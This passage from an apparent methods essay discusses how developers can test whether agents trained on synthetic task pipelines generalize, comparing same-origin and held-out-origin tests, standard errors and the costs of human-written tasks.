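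Developers should report both scores together. In the example, a developer could write: "Training raised the score from 30% to 70% on new tasks from the training pipeline, and from 30% to 42% on 1,600 tasks from eight other origins (standard error of the gain: 3.9 points). The reference model scored 75% on both sets." If the developers will use the results to improve the agent, they should set aside at least one origin until the end, so that they can still test on tasks that did not influence those improvements.

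### When is a same-origin test enough?

A same-origin test is the right way to check whether an agent can learn from a set of tasks at all. If the score on new tasks from the training pipeline doesn't rise, there may be a problem with the rewards, task difficulty or training code. An outside benchmark is a poor way to check this, since an agent can learn a great deal from a pipeline without improving elsewhere.

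It is also useful for comparing learning methods, as *AutoEnv* (2025) does. In each environment, the test levels stay fixed while the environment's own generator keeps producing new training levels, so the comparison uses the same problem for every method. However, a method can do well on such a test without improving the agent elsewhere, as imitating solution programs did in CodeGym.

A same-origin test measures what the developer needs to know when the agent's real work comes from the same origin as its training tasks. For example, a company might generate practice tasks with the same software that produces its employees' daily forms. Zhang and colleagues argue for training on more varied environments, but they largely agree that varied tasks within one environment can be enough when the tools and rules stay stable. If the company replaced the software, it would need to test again.

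### Is it worth the cost?

Language models can write environments for less than a dollar each, as in Agent World Model, so the main expense in adding a synthetic origin is designing a separate pipeline. Barber and Denain report that human-written tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, so the 1,600 tasks in the example would cost between $320,000 and $3.2 million.

A smaller test can be more informative if it has more origins. If gains vary between origins as much as they do in the example, 500 tasks from 20 origins would give a standard error of about 3.3 points, compared with 3.9 for 1,600 tasks from eight. At the same prices, the 500 tasks would cost $100,000 to $1 million. Finding 20 groups of authors who work separately may be harder than paying them. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the cost per valid environment, which makes comparisons between pipelines fairer because some discard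 many of the tasks they generate.

Testing a finished agent on new origins requires no extra training, but a matrix or a leave-one-out experiment requires a training run for each origin. Developers of large models may therefore have to run these experiments on smaller models. The results may not hold for the large model, since BabyAI training had opposite effects on the two Qwen models.

No test set is fully independent of the training set, because different writing models are trained on much of the same internet text, programmers learn from the same forums, and human authors may use a language model to draft their tasks. But shared features are a problem only when real work lacks them. Training and test tasks can both use standard Linux commands, for example, because the agent will use those commands in real work too.

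Adding more synthetic pipelines may not expose such a feature. If all eight pipelines in the example discarded tasks that no model could solve, the test wouldn't measure how the agent handles impossible requests, and the standard error wouldn't reflect this. Developers can check for such problems with a small sample of the agent's actual work. If the agent solved 42% of 50 real tasks, the standard error would be about 7 points, small enough to detect a drop as large as the example's 28 points.
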